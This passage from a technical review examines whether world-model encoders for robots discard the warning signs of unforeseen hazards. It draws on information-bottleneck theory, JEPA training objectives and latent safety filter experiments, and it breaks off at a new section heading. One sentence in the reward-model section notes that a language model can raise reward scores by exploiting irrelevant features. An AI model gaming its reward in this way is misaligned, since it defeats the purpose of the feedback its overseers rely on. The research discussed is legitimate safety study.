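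Giving the network examples of unfamiliar things has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

An alarm that reads the camera frame has access to details the code left out, but it still needs a way to decide which differences matter. One approach is to train a model of how probable each image is and sound the alarm for improbable ones. Li and colleagues object that a low probability among familiar images is not enough to show that an image is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, whether it is unfamiliar also depends on how probable it would be among unfamiliar images, which the model has not learned. In one of their tests, models that fitted the familiar data better were worse at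 detecting unfamiliar data.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems on label blindness and domain feature collapse both assume a minimal code. Whether trained networks come close to one depends on their training objectives. A code that keeps surplus detail may carry some information about the hazard, in which case the minimum error rate given by Fano's inequality falls below 50 per cent.

Both theorems also assume exact independence, which is rare outside constructed examples. In the warehouse, frayed cables might be slightly more common in busy aisles, where pallets move differently. Suppose the parts of the picture that help to predict pallet movement together carry 0.01 bits of information about fraying in a balanced test. A code computed only from those parts can carry no more, so an alarm that reads the code has an average error of at least 44 per cent. Small departures from independence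 therefore help the alarm very little. A strong link would help much more, for example if a frayed cable made the machinery noticeably slower.

Like the bottleneck objective, neither theorem determines what an encoder does with inputs unlike its training data. If all the training images are colon tissue, the label "colon tissue" never varies, so it has no entropy. Every code therefore has zero information about that label, even an exact copy of the image. This zero cannot be used to predict how the encoder will respond to a handwritten digit.

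For example, an encoder might output 0 for healthy tissue and 1 for diseased tissue. It satisfies the theorem whether it outputs 7 for handwritten digits or reuses 0 and 1. If it outputs 7, an alarm that sounds at 7 will detect every handwritten digit. If it reuses 0 and 1, an alarm may be unable to distinguish the digits from tissue.

The same gap affects label blindness when an unfamiliar expression never occurs in training. To predict that the detector will fail, we also have to assume that the encoder will ignore the same differences in new inputs that it ignored in familiar ones. The near-random results on faces and cars suggest that this assumption roughly held for those networks, but the high alarm scores for unseen digits show that it doesn't hold for every network.

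The theorems can therefore rule out an alarm for the frayed cable only if the recordings include frayed cables. Otherwise, engineers would have to test the encoder on pictures of frayed cables, which they would do only if they had already considered cables a possible danger.

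## What different training objectives keep and discard

The theorems on label blindness assume that a network learns a minimal code. How much more a trained network keeps depends on its training loss. Estimates of this surplus also depend on the method used to measure what a code contains, and researchers have disputed those methods for almost ten years.

### Whether networks compress as they learn

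Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that deep networks learn by moving towards the optimal codes of the information bottleneck. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the idea on small networks with a simple yes-or-no task. They estimated how much information each layer's output T carried about the input X, written I(X;T), and about the correct answer Y, written I(T;Y). I(T;Y) rose first, and then I(X;T) fell over a longer period, as if the network were losing information the task did not need. If this happened in general, ordinary training would produce nearly minimal codes without an explicit penalty on the information kept about X.

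*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Saxe and colleagues (2018) found no such fall in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found that the fall could occur with ReLU units if part of the input was irrelevant to the task.

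Much of the disagreement came from the measurements. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, point out that I(X;T) is infinite for a network with continuous inputs and no randomness. Earlier researchers got finite figures by sorting each unit's output into bins and calculating the entropy of the bins, which can hide the difference between outputs such as 0.9991 and 0.9993. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), Goldfeld and colleagues (2018) clarified that such estimates can track how tightly the outputs cluster rather than a true loss of information.

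Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the problem by training networks whose units output only 0 or 1, which makes the information finite. Even then, 10,000 test images give reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten units. They trained 375 networks on four datasets and measured the layers within that limit. In a large majority of cases, a layer ended training with at least 25 per cent less information about the input than at its peak. In one network for handwritten digits, a layer finished only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits. This suggests that the layer had reduced nearly every image to one of ten patterns, one for each digit. However, networks that compressed more did not consistently do better on new images. The relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

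*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) followed the training of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's codes first gained information about the preceding text and then slowly lost it, approaching the limit at which every bit kept about the input provides a bit about the output. Smaller models had trouble compressing late in training. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this result. It proves that models of this general type almost surely give every prompt a different code, before and after training. The code is a very smooth function of the network's parameters, so two given prompts share a code only for a set of parameter values with zero volume. A random starting point almost surely lies outside that set, and training does not move the parameters into it.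 Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same code.

Both findings can be true because the two papers use different standards for when codes differ. The estimator that Conklin and colleagues used compares each code with a set of random reference directions, so two codes that point in almost the same direction count as nearly identical. Nikolaou and colleagues count any difference, however small. A model can therefore compress its input by the first standard and lose nothing by the second. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof does not cover codes deliberately rounded to a fixed set of values, such as those from the 8-token encoder. With only 128 bits available, some possible images must share a code.

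Networks designed to be invertible are an older counterexample to the idea that useful codes must be minimal. *i-RevNet* (2018) classifies ImageNet photographs as accurately as ordinary networks with a similar number of layers, although its input can be computed exactly from its last convolutional layer. The paper presents this as evidence that a network can generalise well without discarding information. But the network does not shrink its data, as *PIE* (2021) notes, and it is invertible only up to the last layer. The result therefore refutes the claim that good performance requires discarding information, but it does not show what a smaller code must discard.

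### Information that is present but hard to read

Codes can hold information that takes an impractical amount of computing to extract, just as the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes even when finding them is impractical. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) argues that a language model's codes fit only one input text, but that computing this text efficiently is difficult.

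Mutual information does not measure how hard information is to extract. V-information does take this into account, because it measures only what a restricted family of decoders, such as all linear ones, can extract. The data processing inequality does not apply to V-information, since processing can make information easier to extract. For example, factoring the product of two large primes adds no mutual information about the primes, but makes much more of that information usable.

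Unrelated variation can hide almost all of the information a robot's code holds about a hazard. Suppose half the cables in a test are frayed, and fraying shifts one number in the code by 0.001. With exact arithmetic, an alarm that reads this number gets the full bit about whether a cable is frayed. If unrelated variation in the scene also moves the number randomly by about 0.1, and the alarm cannot correct for it, the alarm gets only about 0.00002 bits.

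Spiridonov and colleagues measured what simple decoders can recover from nine image networks. For each layer, they sampled patches of the layer's input, trained a decoder to reconstruct them from the output, and calculated

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the input)

In seven of the networks, the first layer with filters wider than one position scored close to 1.0, and the last such layer scored only 0.1 to 0.4. The best predictor of a layer's score was the number of directions of variation it had to fit, compared with its number of outputs. Layers with room to spare scored close to 1 at any depth. Wider decoders recovered more from the other layers, so the scores are lower bounds. Encoders of the same size trained to reconstruct the input scored higher in nearly every layer, so ordinary training had not used all the available room for recoverable detail. A high score would not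 guarantee that information about fraying survives, because R² mostly reflects the largest variations in the input.

Engineers can often train a decoder to find a faint sign of a known hazard in the code, but this takes labelled examples, which they don't have for an unforeseen hazard. An alarm for unforeseen hazards can therefore only respond to differences that are already large in the code. A planner like LeWorldModel's has the same weakness, because it compares codes by their distance, and a tiny shift barely changes that distance. Before the first accident, a sign that is present but hard to read gives little more protection than a missing one. Afterwards it is much more useful, because investigators who kept the old codes could train a decoder to find it.

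### One encoder under several objectives

In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) trained the same encoder with several losses to see which kept a small but important signal. In each 12-by-12-pixel image, a 3-by-3 patch in one corner showed a value of 0 or 1, which changed at random like a series of coin tosses, while the background moved with perfect regularity. An agent earned a reward when its action matched the patch. The patch was therefore essential to the reward, but impossible to predict and outside the agent's control.

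After training, Pendharkar froze the encoder and measured how often a linear classifier could read the patch from the code. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A second environment, a small grid world, had the same logic but different images.

| Training objective | Accuracy, first environment | Accuracy, grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 100% | 100% |
| JEPA | 51% | 51% |
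| JEPA with actions as an input | 52% | 61% |
| Inverse dynamics, random actions | 52% | 60% |
| JEPA with reward prediction | 100% | 100% |

In the cases that failed, the code still represented the background in many dimensions, so it had not collapsed. Its size did not explain the failure either, because accuracy rose only from 51 to about 56 per cent when Pendharkar increased the JEPA code from 16 numbers to 1,024. The classifier was linear, though, so the accuracies in the table measure only the information that a linear classifier can use. A second estimate put the mutual information near zero in the first environment, but that estimate is a lower bound, so the code may still have held some information about the patch. The environments are also artificial, and Pendharkar aimed to show that the failure can happen, not to measure how often it does.

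### Pixel reconstruction

A reconstruction loss rewards an encoder for keeping whatever helps a decoder redraw the image. It usually averages the squared error over all pixels, so the benefit of keeping a detail grows with the area it covers, its contrast and how often it appears.

Leaving the fraying out of a reconstructed image of a cable adds little to the mean squared error. In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, loose strands might change 25 pixels by 0.5. Reconstructing the cable as intact would then add about 0.000125 to that frame's error. If one frame in a thousand shows fraying, the average added error is about 0.000000125. A brightness error of just 0.01 in every pixel of every frame adds 0.0001, about 800 times as much. An encoder with limited capacity therefore reduces its error far more by describing the lighting precisely than by recording the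 strands.

Reconstruction kept the patch in Pendharkar's test, but the patch covered 6 per cent of the image and changed constantly. The encoder also kept features with no bearing on the reward. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of surplus in codes from large pretrained image networks. They argue that a robot crossing a room needs the layout and the movable objects, not the wall colour or the texture of the sofa. Their reasoning is sound for navigation, but a code that discards wall colour could also discard a scorch mark behind a heater.

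### Reward and value prediction

Other world models learn to predict reward or value (the total reward expected from a state onwards). Fu and colleagues name MuZero and TD-MPC as systems in which reward signals shape the latent state. The loss penalizes the encoder for discarding information only when that information affects future reward.

Pendharkar's results follow this rule closely. Besides the random patch, the tests included features that the agent could control and features that had no effect on reward. When trained to predict reward, the code kept the two kinds of feature that mattered to the reward and dropped the two that did not. The method also needed few labels, reaching 77 per cent accuracy on the patch when only 2 per cent of the recorded steps included their reward.

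Reward prediction is an easy remedy for hazards that designers can name, but a poor one for other hazards unless they affected reward in the recordings. If a warehouse robot earns a point for each pallet it delivers and the recordings contain no fire, frayed cables have no effect on reward, so the optimal code for predicting reward can merge them with sound cables and even drop smoke. If the recordings included a fire that stopped deliveries for a day, value prediction would favour keeping any visible sign that came before it, even if no engineer had thought of cables.

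### Inverse dynamics

An inverse dynamics loss trains the encoder so that a second network can infer the agent's action from the codes before and after a step. It rewards keeping information about what the agent's actions change. Designers use it to make the encoder drop moving clouds, passers-by and other things the agent doesn't affect, some of which are dangerous.

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a simple video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. The researchers trained an encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent to play from its codes. The inverse dynamics code recorded the fruit's position poorly because the paddle has no influence on the fruit. An agent using this code learned more slowly and ended with a lower score than agents with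 better codes. The gap widened when the researchers added coloured circles to the background.

Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a traffic light, where the code might omit the colour of the light. In the warehouse, the hazard most likely to be omitted would be a forklift that someone else is driving towards the robot. Training the code to predict the current reward as well does not necessarily fix this, because two states can have the same reward now but require different actions, and the combined loss allows an encoder to give them the same code.

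The result also depends on who chose the actions. In Pendharkar's tests, inverse dynamics could keep the random patch when the recorded actions depended on it, because the patch then helped to identify the action. Training on recordings of a careful human operator who steers around damaged cables could likewise keep a warning sign, even if the operator never explained the detours.

### Latent prediction and the case for ignoring detail

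A JEPA's loss rewards codes that make the next code easy to predict, while a second term keeps the codes spread out. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, Yann LeCun argues that leaving out unpredictable detail is a strength of this design. Much of what will happen in a video can't be predicted from the frames so far. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame. Training a system to predict pixels therefore wastes effort on an impossible task.

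LeCun compares the alternative with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount. The law leaves out the position and velocity of every molecule, which nobody could measure. LeCun thinks that finding a representation that drops what cannot be predicted is fundamental to science, and that higher levels of description drop more detail to allow predictions further ahead. He still wants the representation to contain "as much information as possible about the input", rather than to be a minimal code, as long as the system can make predictions with it.

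The gas example works because the effects of individual molecules average out, so a forecast of the pressure loses almost nothing by ignoring them. Other unpredictable events have effects that do not average out. For example, an observer at a junction may be unable to predict when the light will change, but the change determines which cars move. A JEPA is most likely to discard the sign of a hazard when that sign is unpredictable and predicts nothing else in the code, as with a spark that lasts for a single frame and leaves no trace on camera.

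Rakelly and colleagues proved a result that favours prediction. They studied an encoder that maximises

I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)

which is the information that the current code and action provide about the next code. Such a code, they showed, supports the best possible behaviour for every reward that depends only on the state of the environment. This matters for unforeseen hazards, which amount to penalties that nobody put into the reward. Engineers who learned about fires later could add the penalty without retraining the encoder.

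The objective has to include the action. In a version of the fruit game with a gripper that opens or closes on command, an encoder trained without actions captured the gripper's state no better than chance. The gripper's next state depended entirely on the command, so its current state did not help predict the next one. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation, observations that reveal the full state, and recordings that cover every state. Recordings from a warehouse that has never had a fire violate the last assumption. The resulting code also has to keep everything that can be predicted, and Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller code would serve every task.

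Pendharkar's experiment is consistent with this theorem, even though a JEPA with actions as an input lost a patch that determined the reward. The reward depended on whether the action matched the patch, not on the state alone. A match did not affect the next image, so the encoder did not need the patch for prediction. The gas leak in the unvisited room is similar because its harm never appears in anything the system predicts.

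### Predictive closure

Pendharkar judges a feature by whether its own next value is predictable. Other researchers had similarly described JEPAs as favouring slow or predictable features. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue that these accounts are incomplete because an unpredictable feature can help to predict other features in the code. In their example, a traffic light changes at random, but its current colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. Dropping the light from the code removes its random changes from the loss but makes the cyclist harder to predict.

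Their theory concerns sets of features. Let F_t be the joint values of the features in a set at time t. An ideally trained JEPA selects, among the sets that exactly fill the code, the one that maximises

I(F_t; F_{t+1})

They call this set the predictive closure. The proof has three steps:

1. The term that spreads out the codes fixes their distribution, and so fixes the entropy of the next code.
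2. The information that one code provides about the next is this fixed entropy minus the uncertainty that remains after prediction. If prediction errors follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, a smaller squared error means less uncertainty and therefore more information.
3. A code and the full set of features that can be read from it determine each other, so the same quantity applies to the features.

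A small calculation shows how ranking features one at a time can go wrong. Suppose a scene has four yes-or-no features and the code has room for two. A light is red or green at random in each frame. A cyclist rides in the next frame if the light is green now, and stops if it is red. Each of two doors has an 85 per cent chance of staying open or shut from one frame to the next, independently of the light and the other door.

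| Features in the code | Information about their own next values |
|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 bit |
| Both doors | 0.78 bits |
| Light and one door | 0.39 bits |
| Cyclist and one door | 0.39 bits |

The light alone provides no information about its next colour, and the cyclist alone provides none about the cyclist's next move. A door provides 0.39 bits about its next state. Ranking the features individually would therefore select the two doors, but the light and the cyclist are the better pair. If the doors stayed the same 95 per cent of the time, they would provide 1.43 bits together and displace the light, even though the light and the cyclist had not changed.

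Levy and colleagues also split the penalty for a set of features into two parts. The first is the uncertainty about the set's next values that would remain even with the full current image. The second, predictive leakage, is how much more the full image would reveal about those next values than the set's current values do. Including the light adds one bit to the first part but removes the leakage that the cyclist would otherwise cause. Pendharkar's random patch added to the first part without reducing the second. When features evolve independently, no feature can reduce another's leakage, and the older accounts lead to the same answer as the new one.

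To test the theory, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs with a code of only three numbers on collages of small photographs. In one experiment, each step replaced one of two photographs, and the researchers varied the probability that a random light determined which one. As the light's influence grew, it became easier to read from the code, although its own next value remained a coin toss.

In another experiment, a collage contained two pairs of photographs, and a photograph could be copied from one position in its pair to the other. When copying became more reliable in one pair, the code represented that pair more strongly and the other more weakly, even though the other pair's behaviour had not changed. A further experiment enlarged a group of photographs that predicted one another. The group became harder to read from the code as it became too large for the code, and with 16 photographs the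 code represented a smaller, less predictable pair better than the group.

These results change which hazards a model seems most likely to discard. It may keep an unpredictable warning lamp if forklifts stop when the lamp lights up. But it can also lose a warning sign after a change in an unrelated part of the scene. Levy and colleagues point out that adding sensors for an independent, highly predictable process could displace features of the original observations. They use the theory to explain a report by the Enigma Team (2026) that a small fixed pattern added to the images occupied most of a JEPA's code. The theory also accounts for a finding by Karmann and colleagues (2026) that their model of the game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball, which is more like a falling box than the score is.

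Designers can also exploit links between features. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one photograph, its untargeted partner also became easier to read from the code, though the other pair sometimes became harder to read. Designers might therefore protect a warning sign by training the code to keep something that the sign predicts. This helps with an unforeseen hazard only if its sign is linked to a feature they chose for another reason. The reconstruction result comes from a single training run per setting, and all the experiments tested the direction of an effect in simple scenes, not its size in natural video.

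### A loss that does not force a minimal code

In the theory of predictive closure, the spreading term fixes how much information the code holds. The encoder therefore cannot shrink its code to the few bits that prediction needs, and if the useful features leave room, other detail has to fill it. The information bottleneck, by contrast, penalizes every stored bit.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) combine LeWorldModel with a second network that recognises promising actions. In the appendix to *IMWM*, they argue that an encoder required to be minimally sufficient for predicting the next state can discard a feature that matters for the goal but doesn't affect how the state changes. The planner then cannot tell the goal from a decoy, however well it searches. The second network doesn't solve this if its own encoder has also lost the feature.

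Gao and colleagues present this argument as a remark, not a theorem, because LeWorldModel's loss does not by itself force the code to be minimal. The prediction term requires the code to keep what helps prediction, but does not penalise extra detail that does no harm to prediction. The spreading term controls the shape of the codes' distribution, not what the codes represent. The loss of detail becomes a real concern under an additional constraint, and they list three examples: an explicit bottleneck penalty, a code with far fewer dimensions than the observation, and a rule that selects the simplest encoder among those that predict equally well.

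Most world models, including LeWorldModel, meet the second condition, so the remark is less reassuring than it might seem. Still, unlike a minimal code, a small one doesn't have to discard exactly the information the task doesn't need.

Under this loss, whether the encoder keeps a detail probably depends more on how long the detail persists than on its relevance to the task. Fraying that stays in view is easy to predict from one frame to the next, so keeping it adds almost nothing to the prediction error, and the encoder may keep it even if no task needs it. A spark that appears for one frame is hard to predict, so including it in the code adds error, and the loss favours dropping it unless it helps to predict something else.

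### Reward models with an explicit bottleneck

Some designers add a penalty on stored information, which brings training much closer to the theory. One example is in reward models, networks that learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. A language model trained to maximize these scores can raise them by exploiting irrelevant features. *InfoRM* (2024) added an information bottleneck to the reward model to filter those features out.

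In *Compression at a Cost*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Liu and Shukla examined what such a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models with different strengths of compression on preference data about safety. They then compared the models' internal representations just before and just after the bottleneck, using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many simpler features.

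The bottleneck removed spurious features completely, as its designers intended, but it also weakened features relevant to safety, even though the training data was about safety. The best compressed model also had a lower average score than ordinary reward models on RewardBench, a broad test of how well reward models judge answers. Liu and Shukla describe the compressed models as highly specialised safety auditors that had lost much of their general ability to judge preferences.

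## Robot experiments with hazards missing from the latent state

Robot experiments have tested controllers that must prevent harm using a latent state that lacks the warning signs. Several of them test latent safety filters, controllers that override a robot's planned action when its world model predicts harm.

### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used latent safety filters to keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or toppling cluttered objects. Such failures are hard to define in terms of positions and speeds, but people can label recordings of them. From the labels, a classifier learns to give each code z a score ℓ(z), which is positive for safe codes and negative for failures. Leaving aside a small discount for distant failures, training then looks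 for a value function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

Here z′ is the code that the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is the lowest score along the safest path the model can find from z, so a negative value means the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. Training also produces a fallback policy, which chooses the safest action for each code. Before each planned action, the filter predicts the next code and checks its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the planned action; otherwise, it takes the fallback action.

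Later filters are designed to cover more hazards. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also overrides an action when the world model's prediction of the result is too uncertain. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users change the definition of failure while the robot is running. But both filters use only the encoder's codes, so they cannot respond to a difference that the encoder has removed.

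### Overheating wax

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested latent safety filters on hazards that a colour camera shows poorly. In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The limit was an average temperature of 72°C, measured with an infrared camera (an earlier version of the paper gives 77°C). Colour images usually show overheating only once part of the wax has melted.

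The researchers recorded 180 trajectories in which a person operated the arm remotely, some safe and some unsafe. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images. The classifier's loss also trained the encoders, so both were trained using labels for this hazard.

In each of 20 trials per filter, a simple controller held the pan still over the hotplate, and the filter had to lift it. The filter with infrared succeeded every time, while the colour-only filter failed in 17 trials (85 per cent).

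In most of these failures, the colour-only filter had enough information to raise an alarm in time but not to choose an action that would avoid the hazard. On average, it intervened when the wax had an infrared brightness of 0.587, well below the limit of 0.75, although the timing varied widely. Its fallback policy had learned the wrong action because the world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure. The classifier had a similar bias. After five frames of history, it labelled 13.1 per cent of all test cases unsafe when they were safe, and almost none safe when they were unsafe.

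In a simulation, a small vehicle starts on a hot plate, and colour images show a burn only after the vehicle leaves the plate. The filter trained only on colour images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it continued to heat up but the camera never showed the damage. The filter that also had infrared images drove it off in time.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second task, a robot arm handled an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera can detect a spill when it happens but cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor gives some indication of the contents.

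A learned policy proposed 16 actions at a time. The world model predicted eight future frames for each proposal, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill in each frame. If every probability was below a threshold, the robot carried out the first eight actions and planned again. Otherwise the arm stayed still.

Kim and colleagues collected 650 trajectories for this task and ran 50 trials with a filled bottle. The colour-only model assigned a low spill probability to more than half of the action sequences that caused spills. Here, unlike in the wax task, missing information made the model underestimate the risk. Stopping was safe, so a better alarm could have prevented the spills without a better fallback policy.

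### Measuring what a sensor reveals

To predict such failures before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation and the failure label W. They freeze the part of the encoder that processes images and train a linear probe on its output, e, to give the probability of failure. If L is the probe's average log loss on new recordings, in bits, then

I(e;W) ≥ H(W) − L

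The log loss equals the remaining uncertainty H(W|e) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. That divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is a lower bound on the information about W in e and, by the data processing inequality, in the image. Dividing this bound by H(W) gives the share of the uncertainty that the probe removes.

| Sensor | Share, wax | Accuracy, wax | Share, simulation | Accuracy, simulation |
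|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.903 | 0.981 |

The colour camera is only slightly less accurate than the infrared one on the wax task. The gap in their information shares is much larger, partly because failures are uncommon. About 10 per cent of cases in the wax data used to test the latent state were failures. A probe that always gave a 10 per cent probability of failure on such data would be 90 per cent accurate, but its information share would be zero because its log loss would equal H(W), about 0.47 bits. Log loss also penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, while accuracy counts them equally.

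The infrared result shows how far the bound can fall below the true value. The researchers computed the wax labels from the infrared images, so the true share for infrared is 1, but the probe found only 0.801. In the simulation, the estimate for both sensors was slightly lower than for infrared alone, although adding a sensor cannot reduce the true mutual information. The low figure for colour could therefore reflect information that the image network dropped or that a linear probe could not read, as well as information the camera never recorded.

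### Training with extra sensors

The first remedy uses infrared images only during training, so the finished robot needs only a colour camera. The encoder receives colour images, but the decoder has to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. It can do this well only if the latent state tracks heat as far as the history of colour images and actions allows.

On the wax task, the filter trained this way lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its information share was 0.15, no better than the original colour model's, because the extra training could not add temperature information to colour images. The model learned how heat changes over time and how lifting affects it, so it could identify lifting as safer than waiting without the exact temperature.

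However, this filter often intervened much too early, when the pan could safely have stayed in place, while the filter with infrared input intervened just before the limit. *PIGDreamer* (2025) likewise reports that giving a world model privileged information during training improves safety and performance when the agent can observe only part of its surroundings.

### Calibrated caution

The other remedy leaves the world model unchanged and lowers the threshold at which the filter intervenes. Kim and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration. For each recorded action sequence that caused a spill, they note the highest spill probability the model predicted, then choose a threshold that few of these values fall below. With 50 recorded spills and a permitted miss rate of 12 per cent, for example, the threshold is the sixth-lowest value. If new spills come from the same distribution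 as the recorded ones, the chance that the filter accepts an action sequence that causes a spill is at most 12 per cent.

For the rice task, calibration with that miss rate and 50 trajectories gave a threshold of 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. The colour-only filter therefore had to stop the arm whenever the predicted probability of a spill reached 2 per cent. This can prevent spills, but it also stops harmless movements. If colour images gave no information about the bottle's contents, a filter that stopped 88 per cent of spills would also stop 88 per cent of the same movements with an empty bottle.

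Calibration limits the average miss rate across the hazards in the calibration data, so the miss rate for one type of hazard can still be high. It also provides no guarantee for types of hazard that are missing from the data.

### Loss at the camera and loss in the code

The failure rates in these experiments are less direct evidence for the information bottleneck argument than they appear to be, because much of the missing information never reached the encoder. Even uncompressed colour images would not show the temperature of unmelted wax or the contents of an opaque bottle.

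If X is everything the camera recorded and T is the code, the missing information about the hazard has two parts:

H(W) − I(T;W) = H(W|X) + I(X;W|T)

The first part is missing from the recording, and a better sensor could reduce it. The bottleneck argument concerns only the second part, which is in the recording but not in the code.

The wax task allows one useful comparison, between the two filters with colour input. They had the same camera, but one lifted the pan in 3 trials and the other in 20, so the difference must come from training. However, the extra infrared target could have changed both the encoder and the prediction of future codes, so the comparison does not measure I(X;W|T). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of the same difficulty more generally in *Towards Safe World Models*. A latent state can confuse two situations because the observation was insufficient, because compression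 removed a feature or because the model used its history badly, and an accident alone is not enough to tell which happened.

The diagnostic and the remedies also depend on knowing the hazard in advance. The diagnostic needs examples labelled safe and unsafe. If the recordings contain no failures, H(W) is zero and the information share is undefined. The researchers added infrared because they were already concerned about heat, and calibration requires recorded spills. An extra sensor might help with a hazard nobody considered, but these experiments did not test that.

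### Evidence about the encoder

An experiment in a simulated maze comes closer to isolating the encoder's contribution. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had a planner steer a ball towards a goal in a maze with one randomly placed block. The encoder received the ball's position and velocity, and camera images that showed the block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

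They compared filters that read three different codes, each calibrated to accept about 2 per cent of all hazards:

| Code | Scene pairs separated | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

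The safety encoder could separate most pairs using the same camera images, so the images did show the block. The world model's code contained almost no information about it. Within a typical pair, the two codes differed by about one hundred-thousandth of the usual distance between codes for scenes from different pairs. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It met its 2 per cent limit on accepted hazards overall but accepted 15.3 per cent of those caused by the block.

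The world model's code had 192 numbers and the safety encoder's only 20, so small size did not cause this loss. The world model learned to predict its next code and to infer actions, and neither objective required it to represent the block usefully. The result supports the claim that a code's contents depend on its training objective, but not the claim that a small code must lose the hazard. The safety encoder also had a different architecture, which may explain part of the difference.

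Extra caution led to more refusals of safe actions, especially with the world model's poorer code. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted miss rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the share of safe actions refused rose from 30 to 67 per cent with that code, and from 16 to 28 per cent with the safety encoder's.

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, also found that changing the encoder can make a large difference with the same camera. They compared frozen image encoders with versions trained further for safety. The extra training increased violations in only 2 of 18 filters. In a simple driving simulation, one filter's average fell from 4.96 to 0.60 violations per episode with no loss of success. In a harder navigation task, violations with the same encoder fell from 48.6 to 30.7, but the success rate also fell, from 44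 to 26 per cent. The extra training may have made existing information easier to read, so these gains do not directly measure what the frozen encoders left out.

In *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian studied a cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. Their encoders received the full physical state rather than camera images, so no information was lost at the sensor. One encoder kept only the pole's angle and its rate of change. With that encoder, two runs produced identical codes throughout, although one cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

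They also trained 30 encoders with an extra loss for recovering the cart's position and 30 without it. The typical error in position was 0.6 centimetres with the extra loss and 13.9 without it. The error in predicting the code's motion was no lower with the extra loss, so it could not be used to tell which encoders had kept the position.

### An experiment for an unforeseen hazard

All of these improved encoders had a training target related to the hazard. To test the bottleneck argument, researchers would need to measure what an encoder keeps about a hazard that played no part in its design:

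1. One team trains a world model for an ordinary task and freezes it. A second team, which did not help to design it, chooses hazards with signs that are visible to the camera, such as a frayed cable.
2. The second team makes pairs of recordings that are identical except for the sign. It uses hazard labels only for measurement, never to train the encoder.
3. Equally flexible probes try to detect the sign from the original recordings and from the codes, with realistic noise added to the codes. The first result shows what the camera captured, and the gap between the two estimates the encoder's share.
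4. The researchers repeat the test with different code sizes under one training objective, and with different objectives at one code size. This separates the effect of limited memory from the effect of the target.

Researchers should also run the test both with and without the warning sign in the training recordings, because an encoder can learn to ignore a familiar detail yet respond strongly to a new one. The gap between the two probes would be an estimate, not a bound, since either probe might miss information. Testing many hazards, rather than one carefully chosen failure, would show how often ordinary encoders lose a visible warning sign.

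## When a learned invariance could be safe

An encoder has an invariance when it gives the same code to inputs that differ in some respect. All compressed codes depend on invariances, and many must be harmless, since nobody expects an accident to depend on the sensor noise in a single frame. But an engineer who relies on an invariance needs a reason, before any accident, to believe that the ignored difference will not matter. The reason could be that no hazard depends on the difference, that its effects fade before they reach anything important, or that the agent could not have become so capable without noticing the difference if it mattered. If none of these holds, the engineer can arrange to recover the difference later.

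### Symmetries that designers state in advance

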